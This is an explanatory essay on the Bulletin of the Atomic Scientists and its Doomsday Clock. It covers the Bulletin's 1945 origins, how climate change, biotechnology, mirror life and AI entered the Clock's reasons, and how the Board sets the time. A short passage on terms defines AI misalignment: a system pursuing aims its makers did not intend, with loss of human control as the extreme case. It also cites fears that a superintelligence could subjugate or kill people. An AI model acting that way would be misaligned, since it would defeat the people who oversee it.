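# The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' warnings about new technologies, and their application to artificial intelligence

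## The Bulletin, its Clock and the terms used

The Doomsday Clock is a symbol of how close humanity has come to destroying its civilisation with technologies it has made. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit organisation in Chicago that publishes a magazine and a website, has kept the Clock since 1947. Midnight stands for the catastrophe, and the Bulletin shows how close it judges the catastrophe to be by setting the Clock a number of minutes or seconds before midnight. On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin set it to 85 seconds before midnight, four seconds closer than a year earlier and the closest so far.

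The Science and Security Board, a panel of experts, sets the Clock. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Board's statement explaining the new setting, blamed a "failure of leadership", chiefly in Russia, China and the United States, whose rivalry was weakening international cooperation. The first threat it described was nuclear weapons. Three conflicts involving nuclear powers had threatened to escalate during 2025: Russia's war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May, and the Israeli and American air attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June. New START, the last major treaty limiting the strategic arsenals of Russia and the United States, was due to expire in nine days. In the University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), the Board's chair, the physicist Daniel Holz, warned that nothing would then prevent "a runaway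 nuclear arms race".

The Board also cited record levels of carbon dioxide and governments' weak response to climate change. It warned of "mirror life", cells that a laboratory might one day build from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Such cells could spread through every ecosystem because the normal checks on growth would not contain them. The Board described artificial intelligence as a possible aid to designing pathogens, a new part of military systems and a source of disinformation.

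### Chicago, 1945

The first people to issue warnings of this kind had helped to build the bomb. They worked at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that produced the first nuclear weapons. Their work slowed in early 1945, while colleagues at Los Alamos were still busy, and they had time to worry. In June a committee under the Nobel laureate James Franck sent the Secretary of War a report that cautioned against using the bomb. The biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017). The report predicted that without an international agreement a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the weapon was first demonstrated. The committee received no answer, and Rabinowitch later said that it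 might as well have dropped the report into Lake Michigan.

Franck's committee felt obliged to speak because secrecy had made its members, in the report's words, "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that others could not know about. They did not claim that physics had given them any special insight into policy. Their reasoning fits the bomb better than it fits some of the Bulletin's later subjects. Kennette Benedict, who ran the organisation from 2005, says in an interview with its editor, Mecklin (2025), *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, that nuclear weapons are a state secret, while climate change and AI are not. A warning about climate change or AI therefore has to rest more on expertise, which outsiders can dispute, than on privileged access.

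The day after the bombing of Hiroshima, several of the Chicago scientists met to discuss how to inform the public (University of Chicago, 2020). They formed a group called the Atomic Scientists of Chicago on 26 September 1945 (American Institute of Physics, *Atomic Scientists of Chicago records*). In October, Rabinowitch and the young physicist John Simpson argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a moral duty to warn the public and its leaders about nuclear weapons. On 10 December, the group published a six-page newsletter, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago*. Rabinowitch founded it with the physicist Hyman Goldsmith and edited it until his death in 1973. The words "of Chicago" disappeared from the title within a few months.

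Bethe (1981), the physicist who then chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, enclosed a short history with his letters inviting scientists to join the board. It lists two purposes for the newsletter, formulated in 1945. Scientists were to work out among themselves what their discoveries meant for society and what responsibilities followed. Policy-makers and "intelligent lay readers" were to get reliable information on which to base decisions.

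The movement around the newsletter took a rougher approach and tried to frighten the public, as the historian Paul Boyer describes in the essay collection *Fallout* (1998). The chemist Harold Urey opened a magazine article in January 1946 with the words "I write this to frighten you." The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised one of the group's speakers to "scare them a little" and add some science. The activists reasoned that mass fear would lead the public to demand international control of atomic energy, which they believed was the only alternative to ruin.

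Critics of the Clock often reduce all this to a single line. The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes the Bulletin's founder as wanting "to preserve civilization by scaring men into rationality". Rabinowitch used very similar words in an editorial for the January 1951 issue, but he was admitting failure. "While trying to frighten men into rationality", he wrote, scientists had driven many people into "abject fear or blind hatred". Americans had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation offered the best way out, so they wanted more bombs. The line therefore fairly describes what the scientists tried to do in the 1940s, but it is misleading as a motto for Rabinowitch, who by 1951 thought the attempt had backfired. The Bulletin today maintains that it means the Clock to spur action, not to spread fear, though a countdown to doom can hardly spur action without spreading some fear.

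### Einstein and Oppenheimer

The 2026 statement names Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer as founders alongside the Chicago scientists, which overstates both men's roles. Bethe's history credits Rabinowitch and Goldsmith with the founding and says Einstein headed the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which supported the Bulletin in its first years. Einstein announced that committee in Princeton in 1946, according to Arms Control Today's *Once More Into the Breach* (2021), and the newsletter was already being published by then.

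Oppenheimer took a formal role later still. He chaired the Board of Sponsors for a time, and that board dates from 1949, when the Bulletin became independent of the Chicago group. In the summer of 1945 he had been on, or at least close to, the other side of the Chicago scientists' argument, since he sat on the scientific panel that advised the government about the bomb while officials set Franck's report aside.

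The Bulletin is not consistent about who founded it. Its *2025 Annual Report* attributes the founding to "scientists and engineers of the Manhattan Project" without naming anyone. Seven weeks before the 2026 statement, which he also edited, Mecklin described Einstein and Oppenheimer as "early leaders, supporters, and contributors". That seems about right, since other people started the Bulletin and the two men lent it money, time and their famous names.

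### The cover that became a clock

In 1947 the editors wanted more readers and a magazine cover with the appeal of *Life*, but they had very little money. Martyl Langsdorf, an artist whose husband had worked on the Manhattan Project, agreed to design one for free. She first considered the chemical symbol for uranium, but chose a clock close to midnight because it better conveyed the urgency she had noticed while sitting in on the scientists' meetings. The clock appeared on the June 1947 issue, set at seven minutes to midnight.

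Langsdorf chose a clock to convey urgency, but she set it at seven minutes to midnight for its look, not on the basis of any estimate. "It suited my eye", she said, in a remark that the Bulletin reprints in its timeline, *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The drawing became an indicator in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and the Bulletin moved the minute hand for the first time. Every setting since then has been a shift from Langsdorf's original seven minutes.

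Rabinowitch later explained that the Clock reflected "basic changes in the level of continuous danger" in which people live in the nuclear age, and was not "a gauge to register the ups and downs" of international politics. On this view, a new kind of weapon or a lasting treaty should move the hand, but a passing crisis need not. The Bulletin did not move the Clock for the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, but moved it back after the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere was signed the following year.

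The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has moved the Clock's minute hand 27 times, 19 of them towards midnight. Eight of the Clock's settings are enough to follow its history.

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons the Bulletin gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | None: the first cover |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet tests of hydrogen bombs |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | The end of the Cold War and deep cuts in nuclear arsenals |
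| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korea's nuclear test and fears about Iran; climate change counted for the first time |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear danger and climate change, with information warfare weakening society's response |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Largely the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course despite clear signs of danger |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry and the collapse of cooperation |

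The Clock's moves have become much smaller. Between 1947 and 1953 the hand advanced five minutes. Since 2020, when the Bulletin began counting in seconds, it has advanced fifteen seconds in all.

### The organisation today

The Bulletin now covers nuclear risk, climate change and what it calls disruptive technologies, a category that includes AI and biosecurity. Its free website has more than 500,000 readers a month, just under half of them younger than 35. The magazine comes out every two months for subscribers and reaches about 7,500 libraries. It has been digital since 2009, except for a printed issue in December 2025 for the eightieth anniversary.

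The Bulletin had a single Board of Directors until 2008, when a vote split it in two, according to the Bulletin's page about the *Science and Security Board*. The Governing Board looks after money and communications. The Science and Security Board sets the Clock and advises on what the Bulletin publishes. Before setting the Clock, it consults the older Board of Sponsors, which included eight Nobel laureates in January 2026.

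The Bulletin was short of money for much of its history. Benedict told Mecklin that soon after she arrived in 2005, she did not know how she would meet the next month's payroll, so she phoned friends and neighbours and raised about $30,000 in a week. She had taken the job partly because of the Clock. Communications staff at her previous employer, the large American charity the MacArthur Foundation, envied anyone who had such a way to reach the public.

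The Bulletin's revenue for the financial year that ended in June 2025 was $3.5 million. Donors gave 34 per cent of it and foundations 19 per cent. Another 23 per cent was donated goods and services, and 12 per cent came from earlier gifts that became free to spend that year. The magazine earned 8 per cent, or roughly $280,000, so the Bulletin depends far more on donors and foundations than on paying readers.

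The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has given the Bulletin what Mecklin calls "significant funding" for a year-long project on AI, including investigative reporting. The grant pays for journalism, and the Science and Security Board sets the Clock, but readers of the Bulletin's AI coverage should know that an organisation with a firm position on AI funds some of it.

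### What the terms mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if societies rebuilt over the following decades.

The Bulletin uses "existential" more loosely than this, for almost anything that could bring down civilisation, and midnight on its Clock has always covered outcomes of very different severity. When it moved the Clock in 1953, it warned that a few more swings of the pendulum would "strike midnight for Western civilization", with atomic explosions from Moscow to Chicago. Such a war, fought with the arsenals of the time, would have wrecked the industrial societies of the northern hemisphere but could well have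 left most of the world's people alive. Whether it counts as existential in the strict sense depends on what the survivors could have rebuilt, which is a separate question from how many people would have died. Mirror life is at the other extreme. The scientists who raised the alarm about it feared the widespread death of humans, other animals and plants, which might leave no survivors to rebuild.

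For AI, the source of the harm matters. Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system. The Board's example of a pathogen designed with AI's help is misuse if someone builds the pathogen to release it. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, with loss of human control as the extreme case. Error fits neither definition well. If a language model invents a fact and a military staff relies on it, the result may be great damage, even though nobody meant harm and the system had no aim of its own.

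Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task. The word describes a system's ability, not what the system would do with it or for whom. Mecklin, recalling why the Bulletin first took up AI, mentions the fear that a superintelligence might "turn us all into pets or kill us all". Turning people into pets, if it were permanent, would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

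## How technologies other than the bomb were added

Between 1947 and 2006 the Bulletin printed warnings about many technologies but moved the Clock almost entirely because of nuclear weapons. *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes* (AFP, 2007) gives the reasons for each setting. Before 2007, nearly all of them concern nuclear arsenals, arms treaties and tension between states. Poor countries are mentioned briefly in 1960 and 1980, as are terrorists seeking biological weapons in 2002. Climate change is not among the reasons before 2007, although the magazine had carried an article about altering the climate as early as 1961.

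Rabinowitch, in a passage that Mecklin cites, recalled that the founders had expected science to produce many more "dangerous presents from Pandora's box" after the bomb. The issues for 1947, the year the Clock first appeared on the cover, fit that account. The University of Utah's *Table of contents for issues of Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* lists an article by Kenneth Thimann on the role of biologists in warfare and a memorandum on bacterial warfare from the American Association of Scientific Workers to the United Nations. For sixty years, editors could publish such pieces without having to decide whether the dangers they described should count in setting the Clock.

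### Norbert Wiener's refusal

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. After the war, a Boeing engineer working on guided missiles asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener (1947) refused in *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*. He wrote that Hiroshima had shown that handing over scientific information was not necessarily innocent. He argued that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that the scientists who built the bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He did not expect to publish any more work that "irresponsible militarists" could use. He admitted that the engineer could get the paper from the government, so his refusal served only as a protest.

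That August the Bulletin ran a debate on whether military money endangered American science. Wiener's reply was titled "The Armed Services Are Not Fit Almoners for Research". Einstein also contributed, as did Vannevar Bush, who had directed American research during the war.

Wiener worried about computers and automatic machinery as well as missiles. According to The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener*, he feared that they could lead to worse disasters than the bomb if secret military and industrial organisations kept control of them. Most of his political writing was about automated factories, as Triclot shows in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*. Wiener corresponded for several years with Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union, and the two considered a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists to deal with technological change,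 but the idea came to nothing.

He also changed his mind about withholding research. He concluded that others would soon reach the same results and might care less about the consequences, so it was better to publicize computers as much as possible. His refusal did affect his own career, as he left computing, where most of the money was military, and worked on artificial limbs. But by his own later reasoning, one scientist's silence could not stop a technology, and every later proposal for scientists to abstain faced the same difficulty.

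### The climate, from 1961

The Bulletin's first article on the climate was about changing it deliberately. In "Climate to Order", published in November 1961, the climatologist H. E. Landsberg considered reflecting sunlight away from the Earth or putting chemicals into the stratosphere. *Panic Time* (Kim, 2020), a profile of the magazine, quotes his caution that in changing the climate of the whole world "a mistake could be disastrous". A second article on the subject, in 1970, also discussed the changes people were making by accident. By 1972 a contributor was calling humanity the principal cause of the loss of forests and farmland.

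Kellogg (1978) argued in the February cover story, *Is mankind Warming the Earth?*, that people were warming the Earth by burning fossil fuel, which added carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. William Kellogg, a meteorologist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, was also arguing with some colleagues who wanted to publish nothing about the human influence on climate until they had done more work. He thought the stakes were too high to wait, since governments already faced decisions that depended on what scientists could tell them.

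Kellogg proposed an international remedy, writing that no country or small group of countries could change the course of events alone and that no earlier environmental problem had needed so many international decisions. Drollette (2014), looking back at the article in the Bulletin, found that Kellogg was wrong to expect temperatures to rise in a straight line but right that the polar regions would warm much faster than the rest of the planet.

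The warning had no visible effect on the Clock. The magazine's editor, Bernard Feld, had published an editorial called "To move or not to move the clock" in the issue before Kellogg's article, and the hand then stayed at nine minutes to midnight until 1980, when the Bulletin moved it forward because of stalled arms talks and growing conflict. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that carbon dioxide was warming the planet. Around that time the Bulletin was still printing articles on climate science alongside flat denials that warming was a threat, according to the historians David Kaiser and Benjamin Wilson, whom Kim quotes. For the October 1989 cover, the editor Len Ackland had Martyl Langsdorf draw her clock around a map of the world, eighteen years before the board included climate change in its reasons for setting the Clock.

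Outside the magazine, Kellogg's side won the scientific argument but did much less well in politics. Weart (2011), writing in the Bulletin, says that climate experts were strongly sceptical at first and that several kinds of evidence persuaded them only gradually. Meanwhile, a professional public relations campaign with industrial and ideological motives steered the public away from the same conclusion. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992 and further agreements later, but emissions kept rising.

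### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some of them soon worried about what they might make by accident, such as a common gut bacterium carrying a gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance. In 1974 a committee acting for the National Research Council and led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until somebody had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the recombined DNA from spreading.

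According to the history magazine Distillations, these biologists were thinking of the bomb and of the napalm and Agent Orange used in the Vietnam War. Time's *Doomsday*, a 1977 article on the controversy, found only one precedent for their appeal. In 1939 a handful of physicists had asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

Researchers complied, and in February 1975 Berg brought 134 scientists to Asilomar in California to agree on conditions for resuming their work. One safeguard was a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* so disabled that it could live only in a test tube. The scientists believed they had reassured the public, but Time reported that newspapers responded with scare headlines and Senator Edward Kennedy opened hearings two months later. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a bill he sponsored would have created a federal commission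 to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation. Congress never passed it. The National Institutes of Health had issued guidelines in 1976, and Engelhaupt judged in *90th Anniversary Issue* that any slowdown in the research was minimal.

In January 1978 the Bulletin published an article on how Britain regulated recombinant DNA research. In February, in the same issue as Kellogg's cover story, it published another comparing recombinant DNA with nuclear energy. But the Bulletin did not move the Clock in response to genetic research.

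It is hard to say whether this warning worked or was mistaken. The escaped germ never appeared, as one would expect in either case. By late 1977, infectious-disease experts largely agreed that a scrap of foreign DNA could not turn the weakened laboratory strain into a dangerous one. When Berg was asked on television that year whether he would issue the appeal again, he said he did not know. The episode does show that scientists could pause a line of research together and get rules for it within two years. They had advantages that Kellogg lacked. Few laboratories could do the experiments, a handful of public bodies paid for most of them, and no industry yet depended on the results.

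### Computers and missile defence

In the 1980s, people feared that computers would start a nuclear war by mistake. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a mass Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. A faulty chip caused more false alarms the following June. Each time, officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no missiles. The Air Force then built a separate test site so that exercises would no longer run on the computers used to detect real attacks.

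President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield proposed in March 1983, needed software that would work the first time, in a battle nobody could rehearse. The software engineer David Parnas resigned from one of the programme's advisory panels in 1985 over this problem. Opponents wanted the United States to keep to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which it and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit such defences. The American government abandoned the space-based design in 1993.

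*American scientists as public citizens* (Kaiser and Wilson, 2015) lists missile defence among the major debates for which the Bulletin served as a sounding board. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped to move the Clock's hand away from midnight in 1972, and the American decision to leave the treaty helped to move it closer in 2002. In both cases missile defence counted as part of nuclear policy, so nobody had to reconsider what midnight meant. Climate change and biology were harder to add because they were not part of nuclear policy.

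### Bill Joy's list

The first widely read attempt to put new technologies in the same class as the bomb came from outside the Bulletin. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building materials and machines at the scale of molecules) threatened to make humans an endangered species. His definition of robotics included computers more intelligent than people.

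Joy's main argument was that the new technologies would put power comparable to that of nuclear weapons within reach of small groups or even one person. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and the resources of a large state. He used the example of a novel in which a scientist creates a plague. He added that engineered organisms and tiny machines might copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He took from the atomic scientists the lesson that scientists must accept personal responsibility early, before a project gathers momentum. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of research and to take something like the Hippocratic oath.

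The inventor Ray Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that work on their treatments had to stop because somebody might misuse it. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision for predicting what technologies would do without considering how societies respond to them. The legal scholar John McGinnis thought a ban on advanced AI would fail because the technology is easy to hide and has so many peaceful uses. He also doubted the oath, because governments would pressure scientists, money would tempt them, and many would not know which work was dangerous. Wiener had come to a similar view of his own refusal fifty years earlier.

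*Wired* revisited the essay in 2008 and concluded that none of the three technologies had advanced far enough to make Joy's scenario possible. That conclusion is now out of date for genetic engineering. In January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that AI models trained on genomes can design new viruses that function.

### The decision of 2007

When Kennette Benedict took over the Bulletin in 2005, she found a magazine that covered human rights, regional conflicts and much else without a clear focus. She wanted to return it to science and technology. Nuclear weapons had faded from political debate since the attacks of September 2001, and she saw the Clock as a way to bring them back. She told Mecklin that it took a long time to convince the board that the Clock needed a new design, a large public announcement and a wider scope. Some directors feared that other technologies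 would dilute the mission. Benedict answered that the founders had cared about all sorts of technologies from the start, so she was only extending the Clock to subjects the magazine already covered.

The board agreed, and on 17 January 2007 the Bulletin moved the clock from seven minutes to midnight to five. In its statement, the board declared a "second nuclear age", citing North Korea's nuclear test, Iran's ambitions, poorly secured nuclear material and some 26,000 weapons in the United States and Russia. It also called the dangers of climate change "nearly as dire as those posed by nuclear weapons". It wrote that the effects of climate change might be less dramatic in the short term, but over the next three to four decades could damage the habitats on which human societies depend. In the January–February issue, 14 scientists and security experts discussed the catastrophic damage that technologies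 might do.

Benedict held the announcement simultaneously in London and Washington. Martin Rees, the astronomer who was then president of the Royal Society, hosted the London event at the Society, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science lent its auditorium in Washington. Stephen Hawking came because Benedict wanted a "rock star" of science. CNN broadcast the announcement live. Rees and Hawking belonged to the Board of Sponsors, which the directors consulted. Their presence lent authority to the decision, but the directors made it.

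Hawking spoke about nuclear weapons, the climate, and scientists' duty to alert the public to both. Rees still regarded nuclear weapons as the most immediate threat, but added that climate change and "emerging technologies in the life sciences" could also end civilisation. By including the life sciences, he went further than the board. Brumfiel (2007) reported in *Doomsday draws two minutes closer* that the board had considered bioterrorism and nanotechnology too, but had chosen the climate. The board had therefore considered two of the three technologies on Joy's list in some form, though Benedict traces her idea to the early Bulletin, not to Joy.

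Nobody can tell how much of the two-minute move was due to climate change. Brumfiel gives the spread of nuclear technology as the main reason, and Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, told him the move was no surprise because 2006 had been a very bad year for stopping the spread of the bomb. The nuclear news might well have been enough by itself. The lasting effect of the 2007 decision was to add climate change to the list of threats that could move the clock's hand.

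The Bulletin had already been publishing on the climate for 45 years when Benedict made her case for widening the list, and the scientific evidence had grown much stronger in that time. The Bulletin also had reasons of its own for the change. Its original subject was out of fashion, it was short of money, and a redesigned Clock with a second catastrophe was bound to attract attention, all of which probably helped her case. The *Chicago Tribune* agreed with the directors who thought the change diluted the message, and some board members were still arguing the point when Mecklin arrived in 2011.

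By then the magazine's three areas of coverage were nuclear, climate and biosecurity. The third later widened into "disruptive technologies", and AI came in under that category. Mecklin told Kim that by 2020 nuclear and climate each took up about 40 per cent of the magazine. He called the third area a threat multiplier, meaning that it makes the other dangers worse. Once a subject had its own editors and authors, and specialists on the board that sets the Clock, its coverage no longer depended on a new director taking it up.

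### What the Clock measures

Rachel Bronson, who succeeded Benedict, gave her interpretation of the board's decision in a 2023 essay for the Kroc Institute, a centre for peace studies at the University of Notre Dame. She wrote that the Clock could measure how close humanity was to nuclear annihilation, or how close it was to destroying itself with technologies of its own making. In 1947 there was no need to choose, because only nuclear weapons could destroy humanity. In her account, the two measures differed by the early twenty-first century, and the board chose the broader one.

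This account simplifies the history, but it seems right about the main point. The memorandum on bacterial warfare shows that scientists in 1947 already feared other weapons. None of those weapons could then have done as much damage as a large nuclear war could have done a few years later, so one Clock could track both nuclear danger and the overall danger to humanity. Bronson also says that the broader reading lets the Bulletin ask whether humanity is at greater risk than at earlier moments in its history. A purely nuclear Clock could no longer be used to answer that question once a second danger of comparable size existed.

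The argument then depends on "comparable size", so the board's wording matters. The statement AFP carried in January 2007 warned of "irremediable harm" to human habitats, but the same sentence has "drastic harm" in the version Bronson quotes. Drastic harm on that scale would not necessarily be existential in the strict sense, whereas irremediable harm would.

### Minutes and decades

Bronson calls the inclusion of climate change one of the Bulletin's most controversial decisions. She states the main objection herself, which is that nuclear war could wipe out civilisation in minutes, while climate change works over decades. People who make this objection can accept that warming is dangerous and still hold that a danger which leaves time for adaptation, new technology and changes of government belongs in a different class from nuclear war, which leaves half an hour.

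In reply, she points out that climate change comes in degrees. Rising seas are already wiping out small communities at sea level, she writes, citing six of the Solomon Islands, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear exchange staying so local or so slow. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks climate damage lies wholly in the future, though it does little to support the comparison with nuclear war. The loss of an island is final for the people who lived there, but it does not end civilisation, and a harm that increases by degrees has no obvious point to call midnight on the Doomsday Clock.

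Bronson also stresses that both dangers need a global response and that the existing agreements on both are weak. This is true, but it shows only that the remedies are similar. Nobody proposes moving the Clock for overfishing, which also needs international agreement.

A better defence is based on how long people have to prevent the harm rather than how long the harm takes to arrive. Leaders can step back from a nuclear crisis on its last day, as they did in 1962, but they can't undo decades of carbon dioxide emissions at the last moment, so the decisions have to be made long before the damage, as Kellogg argued in 1978. Rabinowitch's view that the Clock should ignore passing crises also supports this defence, since the build-up of carbon dioxide is slow and lasting.

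Climate change may not stay slow either. The physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert, a member of the Science and Security Board, argued in a Bulletin cover story against cooling the planet artificially, an idea Landsberg had raised in 1961. He warned that later generations would have to maintain the cooling for longer than the pyramids have stood, and that if they stopped, the accumulated warming would arrive all at once.

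These arguments answer the complaint about timing but not the harder part of the objection, which is whether warming could end civilisation at all. One could argue that it might do so by causing wars, including nuclear ones. Mikhail Gorbachev listed ethnic and national conflicts among its likely effects in a speech the Bulletin published in 1992. But climate change would then be on the Clock as a cause of nuclear war rather than as a separate threat to civilisation, which is a weaker claim than the board made in 2007.

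### Four tests, and two kinds of organism

These explanations imply four conditions for a place on the Clock, although the Bulletin does not apply them as formal rules. Humans must have made the danger, it must be able to end civilisation, reducing it must take cooperation between countries, and people must be able to control it. The first condition excludes asteroids, and the second excludes lesser dangers. Mark Strauss, a former editor, told Kim that debunking "overhyped threats", such as terrorists setting off huge forest fires, had been as important a part of the magazine's work as warning of real ones.

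Climate change easily meets the first and third conditions. It partly meets the fourth, because governments can limit future emissions more readily than remove past ones. The dispute is about whether it meets the second.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists expresses the fourth condition, the odd one, as a belief that "because humans created them, we can control them". The conclusion does not follow. Having made something is a reason to think we could have chosen not to make it, but not a reason to think we can control it afterwards. The belief is fairly accurate for warheads, which stay where their owners put them and which their owners can dismantle, but much less so for anything that reproduces.

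Engineered pathogens show the difficulty of getting countries to cooperate. People make them on purpose, and a disease that spreads between countries plainly calls for cooperation. The main treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention, which turned fifty in 2025. According to the Science and Security Board's 2026 statement, its members took no meaningful step that year to strengthen it. The Board complained that Russia had violated international norms, that China was not open about its research and that the United States had withdrawn from international efforts. It saw few safeguards on AI tools for designing proteins and viruses, and thought that surprise gave an attacker a strong advantage.

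It is much less clear whether such a pathogen could end civilisation. Rees thought in 2007 that the life sciences had that potential. In 2026 the Board was more modest about ordinary infectious disease, writing that the decline of public health services put "millions more at increased risk of illness and death", which would be a catastrophe but would not end civilisation. The Board also included avian influenza, a natural disease, among its concerns because it reasoned that people had weakened the defences against it, above all through cuts to American public health. On that reading, "human-made" covers neglect as well as invention, and the first condition excludes far less than it seems to.

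Mirror life meets the second condition more clearly than any other biological threat, if the scientists who studied it are right. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Nearly all organisms use the same forms, left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars, and their molecules fit together. A mirror cell would have all of these molecules reversed. Chemists can already make mirror versions of many important biological molecules, and during the past decade a few scientists proposed building a whole cell from them, mostly out of curiosity and for the challenge.

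In late 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a detailed assessment of the risks of mirror bacteria. They concluded that a mirror bacterium could probably find enough food in many environments, including inside people, animals and plants. The scientists feared for all life on Earth because the immune systems and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail to control it. They asked researchers not to make mirror cells unless compelling evidence emerges that the results would not be catastrophic.

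Nobody has built a mirror cell, so the danger is still hypothetical, unlike those of nuclear warheads and global warming. It is also the easiest of these dangers to prevent, because no industry or army would have to give up anything it already uses. Like Berg's 1974 appeal, the appeal against mirror life asks scientists to hold back before any harm has occurred. It is stricter, because Berg's committee wanted a pause while others assessed the hazard, whereas the 38 scientists had already assessed it. Mirror life might be impossible to control after an escape, so the Bulletin's belief in control can only apply to whether anyone makes it.

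The Board cited mirror life in its January 2026 statement, little more than a year after the assessment appeared, whereas climate change did not become a factor in setting the Clock until 29 years after Kellogg's cover story. The Board wants international agreements and national laws to prevent the creation of mirror cells. Scientists and governments still have to work out which institutions should enforce such a ban and how to write one that does not also stop useful work in synthetic biology.

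## How the Clock's time is set, and what the number means

The Science and Security Board cited mirror life in its statement moving the Clock four seconds closer to midnight, but did not say whether mirror life accounted for any of those seconds. The Board does not divide a move among the dangers it describes and has no procedure for doing so.

### Who decides

Rabinowitch alone set the Clock for its first quarter-century. He decided when to move the hand using his own knowledge and that of fellow researchers, according to Popular Science's *The Doomsday Clock is now closer to midnight than ever before*. He made the first seven moves, from 1949 to 1972. A board took over after his death.

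The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) contains biographies of 17 Board members. David Kuhlman, a management consultant, is a member because he chairs the Governing Board, and he has no say in setting the Clock. Of the other 16, about seven have worked mainly on nuclear weapons, three on climate and energy, and two on biology and public health. Daniel Holz, the chair, studies gravitational waves. Jerry Brown is a former governor of California, and Robert Latiff is a retired Air Force general who writes about technology and war. The only AI researcher is Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies how people and machines form concepts and analogies.

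Having even one AI researcher was new for the Board, whose 2024 list of members had none. The closest was Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in cyber policy. Lifehacker Australia's *How the Doomsday Clock Works* (2018) counted 19 members, including a cybersecurity expert. Lin left in 2025 and returned in June 2026, when Jeffrey Lewis, a scholar of nuclear policy, also joined. Lewis also serves on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's AI models for dangerous abilities, as the Bulletin disclosed in *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin’s Science and Security Board* (2026).

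Lewis can tell the Board things about current AI systems that few outsiders know, but he also works with a company whose products the Board has to judge. The nuclear members raise a milder version of the same problem. Jill Hruby ran the agency in charge of the American warhead stockpile until January 2025, but she left before the Board set the Clock in 2026, whereas Lewis holds both positions at once. The Bulletin also announced the election of Eric Horvitz, an AI expert and managing director at Microsoft Research, to its Board of Sponsors.

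### From white papers to a single time

Holz described the procedure in an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*, a programme about existential risk. The members divide into groups by subject, and each group writes a white paper on what it thinks the issues are. Then the whole Board meets, and the groups present what happened over the past year and what worries them. In recent years the biologists have frightened their colleagues most. CNN (2018) reported that the Board meets in June and November and announces the time in January.

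Some of the evidence is numerical. The examples in the Bulletin's answers to common questions, reprinted by Middle East Transparent, include the number and kinds of nuclear weapons, the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, the acidity of the oceans and the rise in sea level. The Board also considers whether governments, markets and civil society groups keep the agreements they have made. None of the examples measures AI. Many figures on AI exist, such as test scores and computing power, but it is much less clear which of them would track danger the way a count of warheads does.

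The members then consider all the ways civilisation could end and ask whether things got better or worse over the year. Rachel Bronson, who led the Bulletin until early 2025, said in a 2021 interview, reprinted in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026), that the experts have to set nuance aside and answer better, worse or the same. She thought comparing such different threats was a matter of judgement. Holz says that "there's no math involved" and that the members reach the time by informed discussion and consensus.

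The Board asks whether things have become better or worse, but it publishes its answer as a number of seconds. In 2026 it judged that they were worse and moved the Clock four seconds closer to midnight. Holz doesn't describe how the Board chose four seconds rather than one or ten.

The Board can move the hand at any time, as Bronson explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, but in practice it waits. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Clock stayed at 100 seconds until the following January. In September 2026, Holz called AI an extremely urgent threat, according to the Chinese news report *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告* (凤凰网, 2026), while the Clock stayed at 85 seconds.

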